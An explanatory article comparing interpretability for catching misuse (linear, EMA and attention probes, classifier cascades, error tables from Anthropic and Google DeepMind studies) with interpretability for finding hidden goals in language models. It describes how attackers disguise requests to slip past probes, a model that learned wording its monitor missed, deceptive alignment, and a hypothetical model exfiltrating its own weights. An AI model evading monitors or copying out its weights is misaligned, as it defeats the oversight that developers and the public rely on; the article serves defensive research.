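# Interpretability for Detecting Misuse and Removing Hazardous Knowledge, Compared with Interpretability for Finding Hidden Goals

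## What is the difference between looking for misuse and looking for hidden goals?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, rather than what the model produces. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers set up a network and a training procedure rather than writing the model's behavior line by line, and training fills in billions of numbers. The finished model can answer chemistry questions or write software, but nobody can point to the parts that do it. Interpretability researchers try to find those parts.

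Much interpretability research has a safety purpose. The best-known is finding hidden goals, which are objectives that a model pursues without disclosing them and that its developers did not intend. A purpose that gets less attention is countering misuse, in which the harmful goal belongs to a person who deliberately uses the model to cause harm, for example to attack a power grid or to get help with a pathogen. Interpretability offers ways to notice such requests and perhaps to remove the knowledge that makes them dangerous. The two purposes share most of their tools, but they differ in who is trying to defeat those tools and in what counts as an answer, so a method that works well for one can be of little use for the other.

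### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the example question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model turns each token of the question into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the vectors and mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. The vectors at each layer are the model's activations, which are different for every text. The weights are the numbers that determine the arithmetic, and they stay the same after training. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it should arrive at the answer "Austin".

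The question doesn't mention Texas, but something has to connect Dallas to Austin. Researchers can find a pattern in the activations that appears when Texas is relevant. A pattern that corresponds to a concept is called a feature. In Amodei's account, a "located within" circuit causes the "Dallas" feature to activate the "Texas" feature, and another circuit causes "Texas" and "capital" together to activate "Austin". A circuit is a group of features and the steps by which some of them activate others.

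Features are hard to find because they rarely line up with single neurons (the individual positions in the activation vector). A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in representing many unrelated concepts, which researchers call superposition. The usual tool for separating these concepts is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, another network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector *a* as a weighted sum of a few of them: *a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where the *d*'s are dictionary entries and nearly all the strengths *f* are zero. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from 2024, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues,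 2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety plans, points out that the approximation always leaves some error, which can contain concepts the dictionary missed, and that some dictionary entries make no sense to a human reader.

With this vocabulary one can separate three things that people do under the name of interpretability.

Reading means detecting that something is present. The standard tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. To build a probe for Texas, a researcher would collect texts that are and aren't about Texas, record the model's activations on them, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Running the probe takes little extra compute because the large model has already done most of the processing. But a probe only establishes a correlation. It may respond to something that often appears alongside Texas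 in the training examples, and it doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe detects.

Explaining means working out how the model got to its output. For example, a model that answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may have first identified Texas, or it may have simply stored the pair Dallas and Austin. To test this, a researcher can suppress the "Texas" feature and see whether the model still answers "Austin". Circuit analysis consists largely of such tests, often using features from SAEs. Shah and colleagues rate it as needing many resources and giving medium confidence, whereas probes need few and give low confidence. Work at the level of individual weights could give more confidence than circuit analysis, but when they wrote in April 2025, researchers had managed it only on toy language models.

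Changing a model means intervening so that it behaves differently. In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, or turns a feature up or down. For its "Golden Gate Claude" demonstration, Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Unlearning aims for a more lasting change, so that the trained model no longer has, or at least no longer shows, a chosen piece of knowledge.

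Reading, explaining and changing a model can overlap, since one SAE feature can be used for all three. Shah and colleagues classify a probe that stops a reply halfway when the request looks harmful as reading, because the probe doesn't change the computation inside the model. They also suspect that interpretability's particular strength is understanding models, since most other machine learning techniques are already ways of controlling them.

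### One set of questions for both purposes

Looking for misuse and looking for hidden goals differ in who the adversary is. Shah and colleagues sort AI risks this way. In misuse, "The user is an adversary"; in misalignment, "The AI is an adversary". (Their misalignment category is somewhat wider than hidden goals, because it includes harm that a model does knowingly and openly.) A person who wants help with a weapon can rephrase the request, split it into innocent-looking pieces, or come back with another account, but normally cannot see or edit the activations of a model used over the internet. In the search for a hidden goal, the model being inspected is also the suspected adversary. A sufficiently capable model could behave well whenever it is being tested, and its internal workings might mislead an inspector too.

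Developers also test their defenses against misuse and misalignment differently. For misuse, a red team, a group that tries to break the safeguards, acts as a malicious customer. For misalignment, the red team prompts or retrains the model to attempt a stand-in for harm, then checks whether the surrounding safeguards stop it. Real cases could involve both misuse and misalignment. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company.

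The two tasks also differ in what is judged. A misuse monitor judges individual exchanges, each consisting of a user's input and the model's reply. Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges a day, and a hundred of them are attempts at serious harm. A detector that catches all hundred and wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in a thousand still produces about ten thousand false alarms. Designers therefore tend to think in terms of a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes only the suspicious cases to one that uses more.

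Someone looking for a hidden goal is trying to judge the model itself. The most ambitious version Shah and colleagues discuss is an exhaustive examination of the model's internals as the last step before release. They also want lightweight monitors backed by more resource-intensive ones for models whose alignment is uncertain, so the search for hidden goals can also involve screening individual exchanges. But a detection has different consequences in the two cases. If a monitor catches a user asking for help making a nerve agent, the company can refuse the request and close the account. A confirmed case of a model deceiving its developers to pursue its own goal would cast doubt on every copy of that model and on every conversation the monitor had passed as clean.

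Another difference is the labels. Training a probe and measuring its errors both require examples with known answers. For misuse, a biologist or security specialist can read a request and mark it as harmful or harmless. Specialists will disagree about borderline cases, since much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses, but they can refer to the text and write down a rule for labeling it.

Hidden goals have no comparable source of labels. The closest thing researchers have tried to label is strategic deception, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to accomplish some outcome. They use a scale from the study of animals to distinguish kinds of deception. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will come to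 believe. The second kind is the worrying one in an AI system, but the two can look identical from the outside. If developers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, it has most likely learned a reflex, without any plan about what Alice will believe.

Smith and colleagues describe one case that is hard to label as deception. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications, rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, and penalized any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavored groups in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. The model could have been planning to conceal something, or it could merely have learned a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues lean toward habit because the training task was so narrow, but they say that telling the two apart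 would take a separate investigation. Other doubtful cases include models that act out a deceptive character because the prompt asks them to, and prompts that seem to change what a model treats as true, in which case its false statement may not be a lie.

The difficulty comes from the purpose, not from interpretability itself, so switching tools will not remove it. Smith and colleagues note that many of the same problems would affect a detector that only asked the model follow-up questions. A deception probe can therefore score very well on a test set while nobody can be sure what the score measures, which seems to me the wrong kind of uncertainty to have about a safeguard.

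Finally, the two searches have different standards for success. A misuse monitor succeeds if it misses few harmful exchanges, flags few harmless ones, and is cheap enough to run on all of the company's traffic. It can rely on superficial patterns, and there are other safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and restricting who gets access. A single miss could still do great harm if the request concerned a pathogen, so the monitor must miss very few. But anyone with labeled examples can measure its error rates. Shah and colleagues accept low-confidence techniques for cheap monitors. They ask for high confidence when a decision to release a model is based on its internals, and they judged interpretability to be very far from providing it.

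### How hidden goals came to lead the public case

The argument that put hidden goals first is that a deceptive model could say whatever its testers want to hear, but faking the computation that produces its words would be much harder, so testers should examine that computation. Amodei compares relying on behavior alone to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. In his essay, he envisions a "brain scan" for AI models that would detect tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other faults.

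The same essay discusses misuse separately. Amodei writes that companies put filters on their models, but there are a huge number of ways to trick a model into answering anyway (a "jailbreak"), and developers discover each one only by trial. If they could see inside a model, they might block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it holds. He presents this as a hope, and he runs a company that invests heavily in interpretability and wants a commercial advantage from it.

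The emphasis on deception long predates the essay. Smith and colleagues cite several works from 2016 to 2025 that describe detecting it as a key use of interpretability. Even *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* treats the work it criticizes as mainly focused on countering deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behavior by the internal parts and steps that produce it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, lists monitoring AI systems and controlling their behavior among the field's aims. It also covers the unlearning of hazardous knowledge. Countering misuse is therefore part of the field's stated aims, though it is seldom the main argument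 for funding the research.

Some of the people who made the main argument have since become less confident in it. Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that looking inside a model was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He gives up that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argues that critics of behavioral testing hold it to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either, because interpretability tools also have errors and because showing that a model contains no deceptive circuit is far harder than finding one. He still wants interpretability as one imperfect source of evidence among several.

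His team changed course accordingly. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress, and Nanda (2025) makes the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he calls himself "a big convert to probes", which he finds simple, boring and effective. The team changed its methods more than its purpose, since it still wants to know whether advanced systems are safe to trust. But the simple, measurable techniques it now favors are also the ones that misuse monitoring needs.

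### The misuse-only premise

Suppose catastrophic risk from AI comes only from human misuse (the misuse-only premise). Someone might hold this premise because they regard a model as a tool that does what its user directs and has no aims of its own. On this view, there are no hidden goals to find, or at least none that could cause a catastrophe.

The view has some support in how people could choose to build AI. Shah and colleagues discuss "bounded autonomy", a design in which systems carry out well-defined tasks with fixed resources and a human issues the commands. They think this would sacrifice less than one might expect, because tasks such as inventing cures for diseases require deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. However, they propose building AI this way to reduce the risk of misalignment, which does not establish that existing models lack aims. They also expect resistance, since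 users may not want to make the extra decisions that staying in control requires.

AI models would not be safe even if they were only tools. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a tradeoff in which less agency lowers the risk from misalignment but raises the risk from misuse, because a system with little agency of its own is less of an obstacle to someone who wants to use it for something terrible. Anyone who thinks models are tools therefore has reason to worry more about misuse. They also still have reasons to look inside the model, because a tool without goals can contain knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and its activations can carry information about what the user is asking for.

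## How does a probe recognize a harmful request?

A probe turns a model's activations on a text into a single number. A higher number means the text more closely resembles the harmful examples in the probe's training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who used simple classifiers as a diagnostic to find out what information each layer of a network holds. The use of probes to monitor models in operation is more recent.

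### Training a probe

Suppose a company wants to detect requests for help with biological weapons. As with the Texas probe, its researchers start with labeled examples. They collect several thousand prompts labeled harmful or harmless and store the model's activations on them at a chosen layer. A prompt of *T* tokens yields *T* vectors, *h*₁ to *h*_T. The number of entries in each vector is the model's width, which is 5,376 for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. Prompts differ in length, so the simplest approach is to average each prompt's vectors into one vector *a*.

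The probe consists of a vector of weights *w*, as long as *a*, and a single number *b*, the bias. It computes a score and converts the score into a probability:

*s* = *w*·*a* + *b*

*p* = σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

The dot product *w*·*a* is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function σ converts any score to a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 50%, +4 becomes 98%, and −1 becomes 27%.

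Logistic regression is the standard way to find *w* and *b*. Write *y* = 1 for a harmful prompt and *y* = 0 for a harmless one. The procedure looks for the values that make the following loss as small as possible when summed over all training prompts:

loss = −*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

A harmful prompt adds only 0.02 to the sum if the probe gives it a 98% probability of being harmful, but 3.9 if the probe gives it 2%, so confident mistakes influence the fit most. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights because, with thousands of weights and a limited number of prompts, the probe would otherwise fit coincidences in the training set.

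Probe designers also have to decide where in the model to read. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Many probes read that total, but it may not be the best place to read. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on attention and MLP outputs scored 7% to 12% higher than probes on the residual stream, in tests on chemical requests with three models.

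A probe can also catch more attacks if it reads more layers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) joined the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's models, into one vector. Their probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Probes that read fewer layers consistently missed more.

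### From token scores to a verdict

In use, the probe can score each token *t* separately, with *s*ₜ = *w*·*h*ₜ + *b*. Some rule must then combine these scores into one number for the whole text, and the choice of rule matters as much as the probe's training.

The mean probe averages them:

mean score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_T) / *T*

Because the probe is linear, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. Averaging can miss a short harmful passage in a long text. In a hypothetical prompt of 10,000 tokens, suppose a harmful passage of 100 consecutive tokens scores +4 per token and every other token scores −1. The mean is (100 × 4 − 9,900 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.95. With a threshold of 0, the probe misses the passage even though it scored every token in the passage correctly.

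Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic with the same first author, addressed this with an exponential moving average (EMA). It keeps a running value *m*, which moves part of the way toward each new token score, and takes the highest value that *m* reaches anywhere in the text:

*m*ₜ = α*s*ₜ + (1 − α)*m*ₜ₋₁

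EMA score = the maximum of *m*ₜ over all tokens *t*

They set α to 0.5, which had worked best in preliminary experiments. In the invented prompt, *m* stays at −1 until the harmful passage begins, then rises to 1.5, 2.75 and 3.4 over the next three tokens. It crosses the threshold at the first harmful token and is far above it by the third, so the 9,900 harmless tokens no longer keep *m* below the threshold.

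The same sensitivity causes false alarms. If a single token in a harmless text scores +4, *m* jumps from −1 to 1.5 and the probe flags the text. A plain average over a sliding window of 10 tokens would only reach (4 − 9) / 10 = −0.5, so it would not flag the text, and it would still catch the harmful passage by its third token. Raising the EMA's threshold to 2 would also prevent this false alarm, but two such tokens in a row would still cause one.

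The trouble comes from the weight of 0.5 rather than from moving averages as such. With α = 0.1, the stray token lifts *m* only to −0.5, exactly as in the 10-token window, and the harmful passage still crosses zero at its third token. (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues actually average σ(*s*ₜ) rather than *s*ₜ, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. In the example, with α = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, the stray token still causes a false alarm, at 0.63.)

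Cunningham, Wei and colleagues dealt with stray tokens during training by averaging the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens before computing the loss, so that the probe learns to rely on evidence that persists. In operation they switched to an exponential moving average (EMA), which requires storing only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

Their probe reads the reply while the model is still writing it, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may share the same harmless opening before one of them turns to weapons. If every token counted equally, training would push the predicted probability of harm for the shared opening toward 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. They therefore weighted each token's loss in proportion to e^(*z*ₜ), where *z*ₜ is the window average at that token. A token with an average of +4 then counts about 150 times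 as much as one with an average of −1. The harmless opening has almost no influence, while a confident false alarm adds a large loss, which is appropriate because a single flag cuts off the reply. Probes trained with both the window and the weighting worked best, and those trained with neither let the most attacks through.

Finally, the probe compares the combined score with a threshold. The example used zero for convenience, but developers choose the threshold from data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set theirs so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones.

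### Why probes cost so little

The guarded model already computes its activations, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. If it reads *L* layers of width *d*, that is 2*Ld* operations per token.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token. They compare this with Gemma 3 4B, a small model that could serve as an external classifier. That model takes about 8 billion operations per token, since running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token.

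The estimate for the probe wrongly assumes 46 layers and a width of 4,096. The model's configuration file, which a user posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The number 46 probably comes from the older Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers according to *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025). With the right dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations per token. The estimate for the external model agrees with the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which lists about 3.9 billion parameters for the text part of the 4B model. The external model therefore needs roughly 12,000 times as much computation as the probe, instead of the 21,000 times that the original numbers imply.

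The correction makes no practical difference. A probe on a single layer needs even less compute, about 11,000 operations per token, or roughly 1/700,000 of what the external model needs. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) gives a similar rough estimate, with probes needing about six orders of magnitude less compute than a separate language model used as a monitor.

### How probes compare with separate classifiers

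A probe's low running cost is only useful if the probe detects enough. Anthropic already had a more expensive system for comparison. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that screen prompts and replies, trained on synthetic examples written to follow a "constitution", a document that sets out which content is allowed. According to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this way raises the cost of running the model by about 25%. They wanted to know how much of the detection ability would remain if the detector reused computation that the guarded model had already done.

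The comparison covers prompts but not replies. A prompt classifier reads the same text as the model it guards, so the two can share computation, and prompts make up the great majority of the tokens a service processes.

The training set held about 70,000 prompts. Half were attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons, and half were harmless. Models from the Claude 3.5 series wrote all of them, following the constitution. The researchers then disguised many of the prompts by translating them, encoding them with ciphers, wrapping them in known jailbreak templates, or adding the beginning of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

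They tested on two groups of harmful prompts. About 4,000 came from a fixed list of dangerous biology questions disguised in various ways, some of which did not appear in training. Another 2,500 came from people Anthropic had recruited to attack its earlier classifiers, and the researchers kept only inputs whose replies one of those classifiers had judged harmful. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, which contains many requests that look harmful but aren't. False positive rates should be much higher on such a set than on ordinary traffic.

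They tested four ways of reusing the guarded model's computation. The mean probe and the EMA probe are trained the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores. The suffix probe adds an instruction after the prompt, asking the model whether the text contains harmful biological information, with a warning that the harmful part may be buried in a long text or hidden behind code words such as "cake recipe" for anthrax. It then reads the activations at the final token, where the model has already gathered the relevant information, so there are no token scores to combine.

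The remaining method goes beyond a probe by retraining a copy of the model's last layer to complete the same instruction with "harmful" or "not". The copy shares all earlier layers with the guarded model but is a separate branch, so the guarded model's own answers don't change.

For comparison, the researchers trained whole models of five sizes as classifiers on the same data. The largest, XL, was the same size as the guarded model. L, M, S and XS needed about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much compute to run.

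At any threshold, a detector has a true positive rate, the share of harmful prompts it catches, and a false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags. Plotting one against the other for all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it is a common measure of the detector's quality. But most of that area lies at false positive rates that no company could tolerate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore measured only the area between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%. They used a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

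| Method | Added compute, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | about 0.1% | below XS, the smallest separate classifier |
| EMA probe | about 0.1% | between S and M |
| Suffix probe | about 3% | between S and M |
| One retrained layer | about 4.25% | about level with L |

The compute figures for the retrained layer and the two probes that use the least compute are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential. The suffix probe uses more compute than the other probes because the model must process the added instruction.

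The EMA probe thus performed at least as well as a separate classifier that used about twenty times as much compute. The mean probe did far worse with the same weights, which fits the arithmetic of the invented prompt. The retrained layer did better than any probe and came quite close to a fully retrained XL model. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve the results.

Reuse seems to work because the partly retrained models handle unfamiliar disguises better. On prompts resembling the training data, they had much higher losses than fully trained classifiers with the same test performance. The researchers attribute this to the larger model underneath, whose representations carry over to new cases better than those of a small classifier.

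Later work supports adding an instruction. *Prompted to Discriminate* tested suffixes on benchmarks the probes had not been trained on and found consistent gains. Asking the model to classify the text improved how well the probes ranked malicious inputs above harmless ones, even when the suffix gave no meaningful criterion. Naming the real criterion helped further at low false positive rates, which matter most in deployment.

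### A probe as the first stage of a cascade

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also combined their detectors into cascades, with the fully trained XL model as the second stage. They calculate the cost as

total cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. Harmful prompts are too rare to affect the bill. With the EMA probe or the retrained layer in front, the cascade cost less than a tenth of running the XL model on everything, without a significant loss in performance.

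Which of the two is better depends on the compute budget. Suppose the budget is 5% of the guarded model's compute. The retrained layer uses 4.25 percentage points of that, so it can send only 0.75% of harmless prompts to the second stage. The EMA probe can send 4.9%, so its threshold can be much lower and it misses fewer attacks. In the experiments, the EMA probe was the best first stage at budgets below 5%, while the retrained layer generally did better at larger budgets.

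At some settings the cascade outperformed the XL model alone. The two stages make different mistakes, so the first stage removed more of the XL model's false alarms than of its correct detections. This advantage may not hold against an attacker, who only has to get the weaker first stage to classify a prompt as harmless to keep it from reaching the XL model.

That concern applies to the whole study, because nobody attacked these detectors directly. The recorded attacks came from people who were trying to get past other classifiers on Claude 3.5 models and didn't know about the probes, which ran on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. Someone who gets feedback from a probe can search for wording that lowers its score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that probes might be more vulnerable to this than separate classifiers, partly because a probe sits inside the model the attacker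 is manipulating. They called for testing against direct attacks before any real deployment, and Anthropic had people attack the later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The comparison may also slightly favor the probes, because longer training would have made the small separate classifiers stronger.

### Spending more only on hard cases

A linear probe does the same amount of work for every prompt, and it can only add up the contributions of individual neurons. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, propose a truncated polynomial classifier, which starts from the linear score and adds terms for combinations of neurons:

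score = *b* + *w*·*a* + (pairs of neurons) + (triples of neurons) + …

The probe builds each term from 64 learned directions *u*ᵣ with coefficients λᵣ, so the term for combinations of *k* neurons is the sum of λᵣ(*u*ᵣ·*a*)^*k*. Learning a separate weight for every combination would be impractical, because a width of 5,376 gives about 29 million ordered pairs and 155 billion ordered triples.

The researchers train the classifier one term at a time. They fit an ordinary linear probe, freeze it, train the pair term to improve on its output, freeze that too, and continue up to combinations of five. The classifier can therefore stop after any term and still work. When it runs, it converts the score into a probability after each term and stops once the probability falls below a limit τ or rises above 1 − τ. With τ = 0.2, it stops after the linear probe if a prompt gets 95%, but goes on to the pair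 term if the prompt gets 60%.

Oldfield and colleagues trained the classifier on WildGuardMix, a set of about 87,000 training and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to deceive safeguards. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Across four models, using all five terms raised the F1 score on the test set by between 0.04 and 1.35 points over a linear probe. For Gemma 3 27B, the score rose from 88.0 to 88.9. The improvement was much larger for some categories of harm. Accuracy rose by almost 10 points for requests about private information and for social stereotypes, though neither category involves catastrophic harm. Stopping early often matched the performance of the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than the linear probe.

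The additional terms raise the score by less than one point, which is small compared with the drop of about ten points between familiar prompts and new ones. The linear probe for Gemma 3 27B scored 97.8 on prompts held back from the training set but only 88.0 on the test set.

Compute is not a strong reason to stop early either. The full polynomial has about 1.4 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe, but it runs only once per prompt. Its compute is negligible compared with that of an external classifier, which performs billions of operations on every token. In the same experiments, the linear probe reached an F1 score of 86.9, slightly above GPT-4o mini (86.6) and well above Llama Guard 3 (76.9), a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. Oldfield and colleagues caution that they had not trained the external models on WildGuardMix, whose labels may be based on a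 different definition of harm.

Their method can also show how much each pair of neurons contributed to a score. For a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb, the linear and pair terms gave a score of 18.11, and the pairs they highlight as evidence of harm added about 0.005 each. The breakdown is exact, but they concede that it explains little to a human reader because each contribution is so small.

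The polynomial has the same problem with long texts as the mean probe, because it also uses activations averaged over the whole prompt. In the invented prompt of 10,000 tokens, the linear term gives −0.95, which corresponds to a probability of 28%. With τ = 0.3, the classifier would stop there and let the prompt through. With τ = 0.2, it would go on to compute the higher terms, but only from the same diluted average.

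## Do probes still work on real traffic?

A probe's test score reliably predicts its performance only on prompts that resemble the test set. Real users paste in whole codebases, spread a request over several messages, or disguise what they want. Any such difference between a detector's training data and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. The linear probe in Oldfield and colleagues' experiments lost about ten points on new prompts, and that was a fairly mild shift.

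Google DeepMind's 2026 study of probes for Gemini, Google's commercial language model, tests much harsher shifts. Its findings influenced the probes that Google later ran in public versions of Gemini.

### Nine tests for one probe

The researchers wanted to detect when users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained their probes on activations from a layer halfway through the model, using a small training set of 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, which are conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several messages.

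They then tested the probes on nine sets of prompts. Four of the sets were harmless:

- short ordinary prompts from users, with personal information removed
- ordinary coding requests combined with entire software repositories, over 900,000 tokens long on average
- security questions that look like attacks but aren't, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach happened
- multi-turn conversations about security that never become malicious

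The other five sets contained attacks: short requests, requests buried in long code, multi-turn attacks, requests altered with publicly known jailbreaks, and requests that another language model had rewritten to disguise them. Rewriting can accidentally make a request harmless, so an automatic grader checked that Gemini's reply to each disguised request was still harmful.

To compare detectors by a single number, the researchers took a weighted average of the nine error rates:

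overall error = (*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*₉*e*₉) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₉)

The false positive rate on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, the false negative rate on attacks 5, and the false positive rate on harmless security questions 2. Ordinary traffic gets the most weight because attacks are very rare. In the earlier example of a service with ten million exchanges a day and a hundred serious attempts at harm, one more percentage point of false alarms means about 100,000 more flagged exchanges, while one more percentage point of misses means one more missed attempt. With a 10 to 1 ratio between these weights, a single missed attack still counts far more than a single false alarm. Security questions get the lowest weight because the researchers consider it acceptable to flag one occasionally.

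The same weights determine each probe's threshold, which the researchers set to minimize the overall error on separate validation data. They originally gave misses a weight of 1. With that weight, the probe they eventually selected flagged only 0.21% of short ordinary prompts but missed about 70% of the disguised attacks, so they raised the weight to 5.

### Finding a short request in a long text

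Averaging token scores dilutes a short harmful passage, as the invented prompt of 10,000 tokens showed. An attention probe reduces this problem by learning which tokens deserve more weight. It passes each token's activations through a small network to get a vector *y*ₜ, then uses two learned vectors, *q* for the token's weight and *v* for its value:

score = sum of e^(*q*·*y*ₜ) × (*v*·*y*ₜ) over all tokens, divided by the sum of e^(*q*·*y*ₜ)

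One such pair of vectors is a head. The probe has several heads and adds up their scores.

In the invented prompt, 100 harmful tokens have a value of +4 and the other 9,900 have a value of −1. Suppose the probe has one head and gives each harmful token 150 times the weight of a harmless one. The score is then about +2, and the probe detects the passage that the plain average missed. But if the same passage is in a text of 900,000 tokens, the harmless tokens outweigh it again and the score falls to −0.92.

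The researchers tried two ways to make the score independent of length. One was a MultiMax probe, in which each head takes the highest value of *v*·*y*ₜ in the text instead of using the weights. Extra harmless text cannot lower this maximum, but a single stray token can raise it, and a text of 900,000 tokens has many tokens that could do so. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long ordinary prompts.

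As a compromise, the rolling-means attention probe computes the attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result, so only nearby tokens can dilute the score of a harmful passage. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the maximum of rolling means for probes, using plain averages over 40 tokens. The DeepMind researchers added the attention weights and chose the resulting probe for their further experiments.

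The table compares it with three older designs. The last column shows Gemini 2.5 Flash used as an external classifier, prompted to judge whether a request is an attack.

| | Mean linear probe | EMA linear probe | Standard attention probe | Rolling-means attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
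| Long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Security questions | 11.41% | 16.78% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 8.20% | 75.41% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69% | 11.37% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long-context attacks | 99.13% | 1.73% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 5.41% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
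| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Automatically disguised requests | 47.56% | 14.15% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| **Overall error** | 6.18% | 8.63% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The four probes look fairly similar on short requests, but the mean probe and the standard attention probe are close to useless on long ones, which differ only in the amount of code around the request. The EMA probe catches almost all the long attacks, but it also flags three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations.

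The rolling-means probe handles long inputs well, but it still misses about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and over two fifths of the disguised requests. The difficulty with long inputs was how to combine token scores, and a better rule solved most of it. But if every token in a disguised request scores low, as may happen, no rule for combining the scores can detect the request.

Some of these percentages come from few examples. The rates for long-context attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, so 3.03% would be seven misses. The rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are consistent with a set of only 61. Only the large differences in the table are safe to rely on.

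### Better designs or more data

An alternative to designing a new probe is to train an existing design on long texts. A standard attention probe trained this way had an overall error of 2.38%, slightly lower than the rolling-means probe's 2.64%. But training took 22 times the resources, and the researchers had to build a special system to move activations in and out of memory because those for texts of up to a million tokens didn't fit.

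AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, was also used to search for probe designs. Starting from a plain attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at MultiMax by itself. Its final design had an overall error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the rolling-means probe. However, the search received feedback from some long-context examples, so it didn't find the design using short prompts alone.

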